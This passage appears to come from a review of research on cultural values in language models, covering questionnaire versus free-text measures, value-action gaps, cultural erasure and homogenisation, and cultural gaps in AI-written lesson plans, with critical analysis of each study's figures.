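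Several of the changes resemble American arguments about guns, immigration and dating, which is why Johnson and colleagues describe the model as having an American accent. They suggest that the UN text changed less because many countries had negotiated its wording. But GPT-3 also distorted an American text, responding to a request to summarise a speech by Malcolm X with abuse that referred to lynching and the Ku Klux Klan. Some of the distortion may therefore reflect poor summarising rather than one culture's values replacing another's.

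The evidence that international documents are more stable is also weak. The seven summaries of a UN excerpt that Johnson and colleagues accepted seem to include one stating that abortion is a human right, which the excerpt does not mention. The researchers also call the results for a UNESCO text stable. In that text, UNESCO tells AI developers to reduce environmental damage, but several of the summaries promoted AI as a tool for conservation.

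Johnson and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate what could happen, not to estimate how often it does. Current models also follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did. The method is still useful because it tests whether a model preserves a value the user has supplied, which questionnaires do not test.

### Survey questions without the options

A more direct approach is to keep the survey questions and remove the answer options. Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) did this in *Break the Checkbox*, using the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and Hofstede's 24 questions. They told five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to answer as a married, well-educated, middle-class man under 50 from Bangladesh, Germany or the United States. Each model answered in four formats, two of which listed the options, one in the usual order and one in reverse. The other two asked for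 free text and told the model either to take a clear stance or to "feel free to express yourself".

GPT-4o then matched each free answer to a survey option. Two of the researchers checked 200 of these matches by hand and agreed with about 96% of them. An answer that was close to the country's survey result but didn't match it got partial credit. The table shows the average score, as a percentage, over the ten map questions and all five models for prompts in English.

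| Format | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed options | 69 | 73 | 59 |
| Listed options, reversed | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Free text, clear stance required | 60 | 78 | 69 |
| Free text, no stance required | 72 | 72 | 67 |

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match cultures better when the format is less restrictive. This is true for the United States, but the other two columns show no consistent advantage. Individual models shifted much more than the averages, in both directions. DeepSeek-R1's match with Germany fell from 89 to 62 when it had to write a stance instead of picking an option, while Llama 3.3's match with the United States rose from 47 to 78. With only ten questions, one answer at the wrong end of a scale lowers the match by 10 points, but these shifts are too large to come from one or two answers.

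The results for Hofstede's questions are weaker than they look. Kabir and colleagues emphasise that only the free-text formats produced statistically significant correlations with a country's scores. In English, though, that was three of 60 correlations, and chance alone would produce about two.

The free answers did sometimes express a recognisable moral position that a scale from 1 to 10 cannot record, namely that the matter is nobody else's business. When the models answered as Germans or Americans, GPT-4o could not match 5–7% of their free answers to any option. Most of these were about God or abortion, and many said that the matter was private or that each woman should decide for herself. Kabir and colleagues argue that these answers accurately reflect secular, individualist societies. They could also reflect ordinary chatbot caution, although the same models always took a classifiable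 position when answering as Bangladeshis.

### Ratings, choices and advice about the same situations

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, used 5,144 situations from four existing question sets, each with two or five prepared responses. They tested 35 openly available models, counting versions with and without post-training separately. Every model had to do four things:

- rate each prepared response on its own, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me"
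- choose between the responses in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders
- write its own advice without seeing any responses
- choose between its own advice and the prepared responses.

The models also took a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. The researchers used software to label the values in the responses and the written advice, then ranked Schwartz's ten values for each model and format.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
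|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and written advice | 0.50 |
| Ratings and written advice | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and written advice | 0.04 |

The last figure is limited evidence that a questionnaire reveals almost nothing about the values in a model's advice, because it comes from only 14 models and compares ratings of people's general aims with advice about particular problems. When the ratings and the advice concerned the same situations, the correlation was 0.43, so much of the mismatch may come from this difference in subject.

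The correlation of 0.73 probably exaggerates the agreement between ratings and choices, because both refer to the same prepared responses with the same value labels. Chetvergov and colleagues also ran a test that needs no labels, measuring how often a model chose the response it had rated higher and counting tied ratings as half. The typical model did so about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The results for ten of the 17 models with usable data met all of the study's statistical requirements.

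GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, emphasised different things about the same situation depending on the question format. It gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When comparing responses, it preferred a different one in all eight comparisons that included it. When writing its own advice, it suggested consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and regaining control. Someone could reasonably agree with all three answers, so they do not contradict each other, but a researcher who saw only one would form a different impression of the model's priorities depending on which it was.

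Models were most consistent in preferring their own advice. Chetvergov and colleagues scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own advice in both orders, −1 if it chose the prepared response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. The typical average was 0.79. A model would get this score if, for example, it chose its own advice in 85% of comparisons, chose the prepared response in 6%, and switched with the order in the other 9%. This preference may not reflect values, because a model may choose its own advice for its style or because it fits the situation better.

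### From stated values to chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose. It combined 12 countries, 11 topics (such as work, religion and health) and Schwartz's longer list of 56 values, giving 7,392 cases. In each case, a model first rated how far it agreed with the value. It then chose between two actions written by a language model, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

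The researchers report the match between the two tasks as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*)

Here *b* is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and *m* is the number of mismatches. The score leaves out cases in which the model accepted the value both times. Nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's matches were of this kind, so it scored only 0.18 even though its statements and actions matched in 81% of cases.

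Neither figure is very informative alone, because a model that approves of almost everything will usually make choices that match its answers, even if the answers don't predict the choices. The published figures imply that when GPT-3.5-turbo rejected a value, it still chose the action expressing that value about nine times in ten. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest F1 score (0.56), did so about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4's mismatches were mostly in the other direction. It endorsed a value and then chose against it in 903 cases, and did the reverse in 203.

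Some of the mismatches may come from how the actions were worded. In one example, a model that rejected "social power" chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. Shen and colleagues treat this as a desire for dominance, but competent project managers do the same things. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but preferred publicly criticising members of its religious group to supporting them in every instance, a choice many people who value loyalty would also make.

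In *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), models played fictional characters who could give a beggar between 0 and 10 coins, and they also answered a Schwartz questionnaire in character. In the most stable models, characters who scored higher on benevolence and universalism gave more, and those who scored higher on power and achievement gave less. This pattern fits Schwartz's theory, but the correlations were all below 0.3.

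Unstable measurements make such correlations smaller. If the two measures have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation a researcher observes is roughly

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Kovač and colleagues measured how consistently the characters kept the same ranking when the topic of the preceding conversation changed. For Mixtral, one of their steadiest models, the figure was 0.42 for values and 0.31 for donations. If these figures are treated as reliabilities, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about √(0.42 × 0.31) ≈ 0.36. This estimate is rough because they compared values and donations after the same conversation, which could raise the limit. Still, the correlations may be weak because the characters were unstable rather than because their values were unrelated to their generosity. The models date from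 2023 and early 2024, and the experiment provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it isn't playing a character.

### Advice on personal dilemmas

Jeripity Venkata's 2026 study came closer to ordinary use by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for free-form advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a husband who wants his wife to stop working and a manager who is making a mistake. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Jeripity Venkata compared these ratings with a score for the user's country, based on a World Values Survey question that he considered relevant to the dilemma. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey score.

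The country averages below come from his published tables, so the last digit may be slightly off.

| User's country | Advice | Survey score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
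| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

In Jeripity Venkata's figures, Nigeria has by far the largest gap, and Russia, China and Brazil all have larger gaps than India, although he names Nigeria and India as the countries with the largest gaps. The models' advice also differed by the user's country. It was close to the middle of the scale for Indians and more than a point higher for Americans.

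The gaps are hard to interpret because a rating of 4 for a piece of advice and a survey score of 4 do not represent the same amount of individualism. Even for Americans the gap was 0.65, which could mean that the models are more individualist than Americans or that the advice ratings tend to be too high. Subtracting the American gap leaves a gap of less than 0.2 for India and about 1.2 for Nigeria.

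Some countries also score exactly 1.00 or 5.00 on a survey question, probably because the calculation stretched the scale to fit the lowest and highest countries. That would exaggerate the differences between countries. Jeripity Venkata says these countries' averages lie at the very end of the answer scale, but that would require everyone surveyed there to give the same extreme answer. Japan has two of these scores, for divorce and religion. Japanese and Mexican users received almost equally individualist advice, so the difference between the two countries' gaps comes from the survey scores. Jeripity Venkata instead interprets Japan's negative gap as a sign that the models hold an outdated stereotype of the country as group-minded.

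No people rated the advice. The two rating models' scores had a correlation of only 0.58, and their instructions named the user's country, so they might have rated the same words differently for an Indian and a German. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the rating models may share the biases of the models they were rating.

The differences between topics are probably more dependable than the overall gap. The advice was much more individualist than the survey scores on women's careers (+1.85) and arranged marriage (about +1.8), but slightly less individualist on challenging a manager (−0.26), where the models tended to recommend caution. A single individualism score could not predict both results. The study did not give the models a questionnaire, so it cannot show whether their own answers to closed questions would have predicted the advice. But it shows that free advice can lean the same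 way as the survey answers, at least on marriage and gender.

### Observing real conversations

Researchers can also study what a model writes to its users. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) identified values in real conversations and organised them into a hierarchy. Jeripity Venkata describes their data as 308,000 conversations with Claude and says the model emphasised personal autonomy and enabling the individual.

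This avoids artificial dilemmas, but it makes cultural comparisons harder because users don't all ask the same questions. If people in one country mostly ask for help with code and people in another ask about family disputes, Claude will express different values to them even if it would answer the same request the same way in both countries. An emphasis on autonomy could come from the model or from users who want help getting their own way. There is also no record of what someone from Nigeria or Germany would have said in the same conversation. To learn about culture from such data, researchers would need to compare similar requests from different countries and ask people there to judge the replies.

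### Reasons for the mismatch

The simplest explanation for the mismatch is that the questionnaires are bad. Response bias distorts the scores, and general statements may have little to do with the problems people bring to a chatbot. Chetvergov and colleagues' results partly support this, since closed ratings were much closer to the written advice when both concerned the same situations. But the task and the models also changed between the 0.04 and 0.43 results, so the difference does not measure how much better a good questionnaire would be.

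Another possibility is that the models' priorities really depend on context. Deployment context can change a model's choices, and the models in Jeripity Venkata's study favoured independence in marriage and caution at work. People are similar. In the study by Yao and colleagues, participants' Schwartz questionnaires were barely better than chance at predicting which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation. But a person's own questionnaire predicted better than one from a participant with very different values, so it contained some information about that person.

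Shen and colleagues point out that psychologists have long studied the gap between people's stated values and their actions, for example between environmental values and recycling among students in Hong Kong. A poor match between answers to a general questionnaire and particular decisions is therefore not unique to language models. It also doesn't show that models have values in the way people do, because a program with no stable preferences would produce a poor match too.

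The third explanation is that the software misclassifies the text. Chetvergov and colleagues applied five scoring methods to the same written advice. One found no value in 47% of the answers, while another found several values in 96% of them. Agreement with a reference method on each answer's top value ranged from 31% to 82%. Human annotators who labelled 200 of the answers agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so part of the difficulty is in the task itself.

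Random scoring errors mostly cancel out over thousands of answers, but systematic errors do not. If a program labels every mention of a lawyer or a doctor as "security", all models will appear to give more weight to security in their writing than in their questionnaire ratings. The ranking of values could then differ between the two formats even if the models' priorities are the same in both.

Classifying a position is much easier than identifying the value behind it. GPT-4o did well in the study by Kabir and colleagues, where it only had to decide which survey option a text supported. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared mainly about accuracy and the one from China about public safety and social order, but a program that read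 only their conclusions could not detect this difference.

Yao and colleagues avoided some of this guesswork by asking participants to rank the relevant values before writing a response. A language model judged 95% of the responses to be consistent with the writer's values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, it still judged 85% consistent. The model could detect whether a response broadly fitted a set of values, but it often missed a change in their order, and most value questionnaires are designed to measure that order.

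## What cultural erasure is and how it is measured

Researchers use the term "cultural erasure" for cases where a model leaves certain cultures out of its answers or presents them too narrowly, for example only as places to do business. This can happen even in polite, accurate answers about where to travel or what a city is like. A model can therefore harm a culture without expressing any hostile value. A values questionnaire would not detect this harm, because it comes from what the model leaves out.

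*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a 2025 paper by Mollema. When people ask ChatGPT "What gives life to the body?", its answers draw on sources such as Western biology and Christianity but don't mention *okra* or *sunsum*, two concepts the Akan people of West Africa use to explain what a person is made of. Someone who learned about the subject only from chatbots would never find out that Akan beliefs exist, even though nothing in such an answer is hostile to them.

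### Omission and simplification

*Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2025) divides erasure into omission, where a culture does not appear at all, and simplification, where it appears but the model reduces it to one dimension.

Qadri and colleagues looked for simplification by having language models describe cities around the world and measuring how much of each description dealt with culture and how much with economics. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, descriptions of places in the poorer Global South contained less about culture than descriptions of places in the richer Global North. Qadri and colleagues connect this to an old habit in Western media of treating the North as the home of culture and civilisation and the South as a site of economic potential. Such descriptions may be true, but if models keep describing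 southern cities by their ports and factories, readers learn little about how people there live.

To look for omission, the researchers asked for travel recommendations for people interested in culture and counted how often each country came up. They treated a country as minimally represented if it appeared in fewer than 10% of the recommendations. This threshold is demanding because the world has roughly 195 countries, which could average 10% only if each recommendation named about 20. If each one named five, the average would be under 3%, and most countries would count as minimally represented even if the model chose fairly. The ranking of countries is therefore more informative than the number that fall below the threshold.

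### Which countries models choose as examples

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) reports a much larger count of the countries that models mention. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to help write 1,320 questions about culture that name no country. The questions cover 66 subjects, from etiquette to film, and were translated into 23 other languages, making 31,680 in all. A typical prompt is about what values shape family life "in region/place" and ends "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." The researchers put every question to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3.2, then used GPT-4o mini to list the countries in each answer. It was right about 98% of the time in a check of 264 answers, which covered only English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque.

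The models mostly chose a country where the language of the prompt is official. The share of such answers ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It also varied by language, from 31% in English to 83% in Assamese. Models named a wider range of countries in languages that are common on the web, averaging 157 countries in English and 49 in Hausa.

When the models chose a country from outside the prompt's language area, they mostly chose from a small group. Together, the eight models named Japan about 13,300 times, the United States 9,500, and India and China about 3,900 each. They named Egypt, the only African country among the study's twelve most mentioned, about 1,300 times. When prompted in English, for which the United States counts as a home country, the models still named Japan more often than the United States (2,893 times against 2,028).

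The study's title overstates how general this is. Japan came first for five of the eight models and tied with the United States for Gemini, while GPT-4o mini and Command R named the United States more often. The totals also favour Japan, because they leave out American mentions in English but include the many Japanese ones. In the 22 languages that are official in neither country, Japan's lead shrinks to about 10,400 mentions against 8,800, and each country leads in 11 of them. Japan tends to lead in widely used languages such as Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the United States in less widely used ones such as Hausa, Amharic and Basque. Japan was also less prominent in answers about politics and history.

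### Before and after post-training

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared, in English only, eight openly available models before and after post-training to find out where the preference comes from. The table shows the averages for 1,320 questions.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no usable place | 243 | 13 |
| Mentions of Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Mentions of the United States | 299 | 343 |
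| Mentions of India | 146 | 92 |
| Different countries named | 116 | 149 |
| Evenness of mentions (1 = all equal) | 0.73 | 0.65 |

After post-training, the models named more countries but spread their mentions less evenly. The researchers conclude that post-training increases the focus on both Japan and the United States. The evidence is much stronger for Japan, which gained mentions in all eight models, than for the United States, which gained in four and lost in four. Much of the average increase for the United States disappears after allowing for missing answers. As a share of usable answers, mentions of Japan rose from about 14% to 26%, while mentions of the United States fell from 28% to 26%.

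The two sets of models got slightly different prompts. A model without post-training tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so the researchers began its prompt with worked examples, two of which named a country. They discarded answers that merely copied those countries. When they gave the prompt with worked examples to three post-trained OLMo models, the broad pattern remained.

OLMo's published training stages show that most of the change came early in post-training, when the model is trained to imitate example answers. The country that gained the most mentions at this stage differed between models. In a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395 and mentions of America from 186 to 212. In an OLMo 2 model of the same size, American mentions rose from 97 to 520 and Japanese ones from 64 to 130. The example answers probably differed in which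 countries they featured, but nobody has yet tested this by changing them.

### Why "Western bias" is too simple

In 2024, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues) reported that OpenAI's GPT models often answered questions in other languages with holidays, songs and opinions from English-speaking culture. The eight newer models usually chose a country that matched the language, which does not fit the idea that models default to Western culture everywhere. Models may have improved, but the instruction to choose a place could also have led them to pick one where people speak the language.

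A model can mention Japan often without its answers reflecting Japanese values. It could use Japan as its example of family life and still advise the user to put independence first.

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compared people with six models. When asked to pick a successful country and write about it, 47% of people chose an Asian one, while each model did so in 57–100% of its answers. North American countries made up 21% of people's choices and African countries 8%, but only one model, Gemini 1.5, chose any African country. But when listing Olympic swimmers, people named more Asian athletes than any model did. In both this study and the 24-language one, African countries featured little in the models' answers. Comparing only "Western" and "non-Western" answers would hide this, because Japan and Nigeria would be in the same category.

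### What a claim of erasure has to specify

A low count is not enough to establish erasure. Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims it has to specify six things:

- the target, meaning who or what the model has erased
- the text in which this happened
- the background conditions, meaning the social or historical pattern that the text continues
- the base knowledge, meaning the information that the text ought to reflect
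- a better alternative to the text
- the de-emphasis, meaning how the text gives the target less weight than the alternative does.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a program summarised a news report about thieves in Edinburgh who posed as police officers to rob tourists. The report said that some victims were Chilean or Chinese and that the suspects looked southern European, but the summary left out every nationality. Liu and colleagues don't call this erasure, because they know of no harmful pattern that it continues, and they are not sure that a summary with the nationalities would be better. But they do see erasure in a summary saying that a man "died in an officer-involved shooting" when police shot him, because news media have a record of playing down police violence in this way.

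This requirement could make it hard to recognise the erasure of a group so neglected that nobody has documented it. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting patterns in the past behaviour of language software as background. A researcher could therefore first count who is missing and then investigate whether the gap continues older neglect.

They reviewed nine papers on erasure in language technology and found that few described what a better output would look like. Several papers referred to "power asymmetries" or "social hierarchies" but did not always say between whom. The table shows how the two studies of cultural content compare against the six requirements. The entries for Qadri and colleagues' study are based on Liu and colleagues' reading of it.

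| Requirement | Qadri and colleagues | Fernandez de Landa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Cultures and their complexity | No particular culture |
| Text | City descriptions and travel recommendations | Short answers to questions that name no country |
| Background | Western portrayals of the Global North and South | None that would explain the focus on Japan |
| Base knowledge | Unstated; probably knowledge of the world's cultures | Unstated; examples from anywhere would do |
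| Alternative | Unstated; apparently equal treatment | Unstated; the evenness score rewards equal mention |
| De-emphasis | Fewer cultural themes, fewer recommendations | Fewer mentions |

Qadri and colleagues have the stronger case, because they name the pattern that worries them and look for it in tasks that people use chatbots for. Their case is weaker on what models should do instead. If equal treatment is the goal, a description of a port city should contain as much about culture as a description of Florence, whatever the user wants to know. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues reasonably describe their result as bias rather than erasure. Their counts show which countries dominate, but to say that a model erases Nigerian culture, a researcher would still have to identify answers that should have mentioned Nigeria.

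### Three baselines and three verdicts

Most of these difficulties come down to the baseline, which is the amount of attention a culture should have received. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, chose one explicitly. They took ten models, from GPT-2 to copies of Meta's LLaMA, and calculated the probability that each would complete sentences such as "I live in" with the name of each of 127 countries. They compared this with the country's share of the world's English speakers and counted a country as erased if

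share of English speakers / model's probability > 3

GPT-2, for example, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Twenty-two of the countries were erased by at least one model, and all ten models erased Eswatini, Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda and Madagascar. These models are old and mostly small, and the later count in 24 languages measured something different, so it can't show whether newer models erase these five countries less.

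Schwöbel and colleagues also calculated an overall erasure score, which adds up the shortfalls of the erased countries and gives more weight to those with more English speakers. GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 when the baseline was each country's share of English speakers, and 0.08 when it was each country's share of mentions in the training text. The model therefore reflected its training text fairly closely but the distribution of English speakers poorly, so whether it erased any countries depends on which of the two it should reflect. Liu and colleagues question the choice of English speakers and ask why the probabilities should not match, for example, the share of the model's users in each country.

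The Portuguese answers in the 24-language count show how much the choice matters. Portuguese is an official language of nine countries. When the models answered in Portuguese and chose one of these countries, about 80% of the mentions were of Brazil and about 20% were of the other eight combined. The table applies Schwöbel and colleagues' rule to those eight.

| Baseline | Share the eight should get | Divided by the 20% they got | Verdict |
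|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mention | 8/9, or 89% | 4.5 | Erased |
| Population share | About 29% | About 1.5 | Not erased |
| What the user needs | Depends on who is asking | Cannot be calculated from totals | Varies by user |

Mentioning every country equally would give São Tomé and Príncipe, with under a quarter of a million people, as much attention as Brazil. That might suit an encyclopedia, but few people would expect it from a chatbot's examples. Population share seems fairer, but it would let a model almost ignore small cultures, including some of those most at risk of disappearing. The threshold is also a judgement. Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3 for mathematical convenience and mention that an American guideline on fair hiring would imply 1.25. At 1.25, the eight countries would also count as erased when measured by population share.

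The third baseline is the most relevant to a person using a chatbot. Someone in Maputo who asks in Portuguese what to expect at a wedding probably needs to know about weddings in Mozambique. An answer about Brazil would fail that person even if the totals matched the population, though it would be fine for a Brazilian. To use this baseline, researchers need to know who is asking and why, information that was deliberately left out of the 24-language count. The baseline is also limited because users can't ask for something they have never heard of. A model that met only stated needs would rarely mention the Akan idea of *sunsum* to anyone who didn't already know it.

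### Erasure in one answer and homogenisation across many

The baseline is much clearer when a model edits a person's writing, because the edit can be compared with the original. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) reports on 22,350 texts that models produced from writing in different varieties of English. On average, the models removed 10.26% of the cultural markers, often while keeping the meaning. Politeness conventions, honorifics and words that express a relationship disappeared 1.9 times as often as distinctive vocabulary. Telling the models to preserve such features reduced the loss by 29%. The user's purpose still matters, since someone who asks for a letter in standard American business English may want the markers removed.

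*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenisation, a different problem from erasure, as reduced diversity across users' outputs. It can happen even when each person's text gets better. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the collection less varied. If a thousand people ask for help with a story about a family celebration and all get a similar dinner scene, no single story has erased anything, and the loss is visible only when someone compares them.

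A researcher who has the six things that Liu and colleagues list can therefore argue that a single answer shows erasure. Showing homogenisation requires many texts by different people, some written with AI and some without. To show that the homogenisation is cultural, the researcher also needs writers from at least two cultures, because everyone's writing could become less varied while the differences between the cultures remained.

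Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment of this kind with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Everyone wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and then drafted an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, much like the sentence completion in an email program.

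With the suggestions, the Indian participants wrote more like the Americans. They chose Western topics more often and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. The suggestions also sped up the Americans' writing more than the Indians'. Because the suggestions were assigned at random, they probably caused the shift in the Indian participants' writing. But the four groups had only 24 to 36 people each, and all the participants worked on an English-language website for paid studies, so people who write mainly in Hindi or Tamil might react differently.

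Using a variety of AI products may not prevent this. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites several studies in which writing became more alike even when people used models from different companies. Daryani and other researchers at the University of Southern California also warn of a feedback loop, described in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*. In this loop, people publish text that models helped to write, developers train new models on it, and the range of expression narrows further. The loop is plausible, but to confirm it, researchers would have to follow what people in several countries write over many years and separate the influence of AI from that of films, schools and migration.

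## Evidence on cultural erasure in teaching and learning

Pupils are still learning the subject, so they are less able to check a chatbot's answer and may not notice when something is missing. When a teacher takes a lesson plan from a chatbot, any gap in the plan reaches the whole class. Klein (2025), in *Why AI May Not Be Ready to Write Your Lesson Plans*, cites a US survey from autumn 2024 in which 38% of teachers said they used AI to plan lessons.

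Erasure is in one respect easier to judge in schools, because a curriculum sets out what pupils should learn. In other settings, it is often unclear how much attention a culture should have received. If a curriculum calls for a lesson on equal rights for people with disabilities and the lesson plan mentions no disability law or activist, the plan has a clear gap.

### Civics lesson plans

For *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (2025), Trust, Maloy and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in August 2024 for lessons on the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. They had first asked ten history teachers how they would word such a request. Most wrote a broad one, so the researchers used two short prompts for each standard, one for a lesson plan and one for a "highly interactive" lesson plan. They got 310 plans with 2,230 activities, such as warm-up discussions,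 group readings and homework. Gemini produced fewer plans than the others because it declined some requests about elections and political protest.

The researchers then looked for multicultural content in each activity and rated it on a four-level scale by the education scholar James Banks:

- Contributions: the activity mentions a notable person or holiday, such as Martin Luther King Jr. Day.
- Additive: it adds material about a group but leaves the main story unchanged.
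- Transformation: pupils study events as excluded groups experienced them. A lesson on westward expansion would include Indigenous people who lost their land and Chinese railway workers who faced discrimination.
- Social action: pupils do something about a present-day problem.

An activity needed specific content to get a rating, so the words "civil rights" alone did not count. Of the 142 rated activities in the published table, 137 were additive, four were contributions and one was a transformation. In a typical additive activity, groups would study protests, including the 1963 March on Washington and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, but with no guidance on how different participants saw them.

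Trust and colleagues report that 94% of the activities in these plans had no multicultural content, while Klein reports that 23–27% of each chatbot's lessons had some. The figures are compatible because the first counts activities and the second counts lessons. The average plan had about seven activities, and a plan with multicultural content in just one activity counts as a lesson with such content, even though its other activities have none.

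| Chatbot | Plans | Activities | Rated activities | Share of activities | Share of plans with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 106 | 775 | 67 | 8.6% | 25% |
| Copilot | 106 | 775 | 34 | 4.4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 98 | 680 | 41 | 6.0% | 27% |

Trust and colleagues give slightly higher shares of activities (11%, 5% and 7%), apparently because their total included only classroom activities, not homework or extension tasks. Trust told Klein that even the lesson figures may be too high to apply elsewhere. The multicultural content appeared almost entirely in lessons on standards about diverse groups, and many states have fewer such standards than Massachusetts.

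The 6% figure does not establish erasure by itself, because many activities have little room for multicultural content, such as a warm-up that asks what pupils already know about elections. The researchers also had no teacher-written plans for comparison. They cite earlier studies that found similar gaps in the materials teachers sell to one another online, so the chatbots may be continuing an old problem.

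The content of individual plans is stronger evidence. A ChatGPT plan on civil rights and equal protection for race, gender and disability named no women's rights or disability rights activists and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Lessons on the rights and responsibilities of citizens did not cover when Black Americans, Indigenous people and women gained citizenship. A lesson on political courage described Lincoln's and Kennedy's positions on civil rights without naming a Black civil rights leader, although one of ChatGPT's plans suggested Rosa Parks as an example of such courage. The researchers got only one plan per prompt, however, and a second attempt might have filled some of these gaps.

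A chatbot may also plan a different lesson depending on how the teacher describes the school. In *ChatGPT's pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, Rubel and Goidel (2026) used ChatGPT-4 to generate 45 eighth-grade lesson plans on probability. Some prompts mentioned a "successful school", some a "struggling school" and some neither. The plans for successful schools included additional mathematical concepts and more advanced technology, while those for struggling schools included more monitoring, reinforcement and emotional support.

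Some of this may be sensible, since a class that has fallen behind may need more practice. It is a problem if pupils get less mathematics because of one word about their school. The prompts mentioned no culture, so the study is only indirect evidence about culture. The effect would matter most where schools that teachers call "struggling" mainly serve one ethnic or language group.

### Stories about pupils and explanations written for them

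Teachers also use models to write examples and stories. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) analysed 150,000 very short stories that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, wrote about American classrooms. Half the prompts asked for a story about a student who excels in a subject, and half for one about a star student who helps a struggling student. No prompt mentioned ethnicity. The researchers looked for erasure, stereotyping and subordination (giving some groups a lower position than others).

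Only 47 stories explicitly discussed Native Americans. Most stories did not state anyone's ethnicity, so this count is hard to compare with the share of Native American pupils in real classrooms. The stories' descriptions of Native Americans are more informative. More than three quarters of the 47 treated Native Americans as a historical subject that other people study, and stories about a Native American student who did well in science or mathematics tended to present this as extremely rare.

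The evidence of subordination is easier to interpret because it comes from comparing characters in stories generated from the same prompts. In about 93% of the 13,346 stories with a character called Maria, she was a struggling pupil who needed help. Sarah, the most common name, needed help in less than a quarter of her stories and gave it in about half. One such story would do little harm, but a class that read dozens might notice which characters usually need help. The researchers chose especially harmful stories to quote in full, so those are less representative. All five models are now old, and newer ones may assign the roles differently.

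In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) studied the explanations that models choose and write for different students. They told each model that it was teaching a student described by one of 27 labels in six groups, such as "Hispanic" or "low-income". In one task, the model picked one of several ready-made explanations at different levels of difficulty. In the other, it wrote its own, and the researchers estimated the US school grade needed to read it from features such as word and sentence length. The three main models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B.

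When the models wrote explanations, all three matched the difficulty of the text to stereotypes about disability, income and national origin. When they chose from ready-made texts, the pattern often reversed. GPT-4o, for instance, chose harder texts for pupils it was told were physically disabled or neurodivergent. Testing only one of these tasks would therefore have been misleading.

To compare groups, the researchers standardised the average result *F* for each label:

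*Z* = (*F* − group average) / standard deviation within the group

The paper's mean absolute bias is the average size of *Z* in a group, ignoring sign, and its maximum difference bias is the highest *Z* minus the lowest. As published, these formulas discard the size of the difference in grade level between labels. Suppose a group has two labels, and a model writes at grade 8.0 for one and 8.2 for the other. The two *Z* values are −1 and 1, so the mean absolute bias is 1 and the maximum difference bias is 2. If the model wrote at grades 6 and 12, the scores would be the same. The finding that bias was greatest for income and disability is therefore hard to interpret without the original grades.

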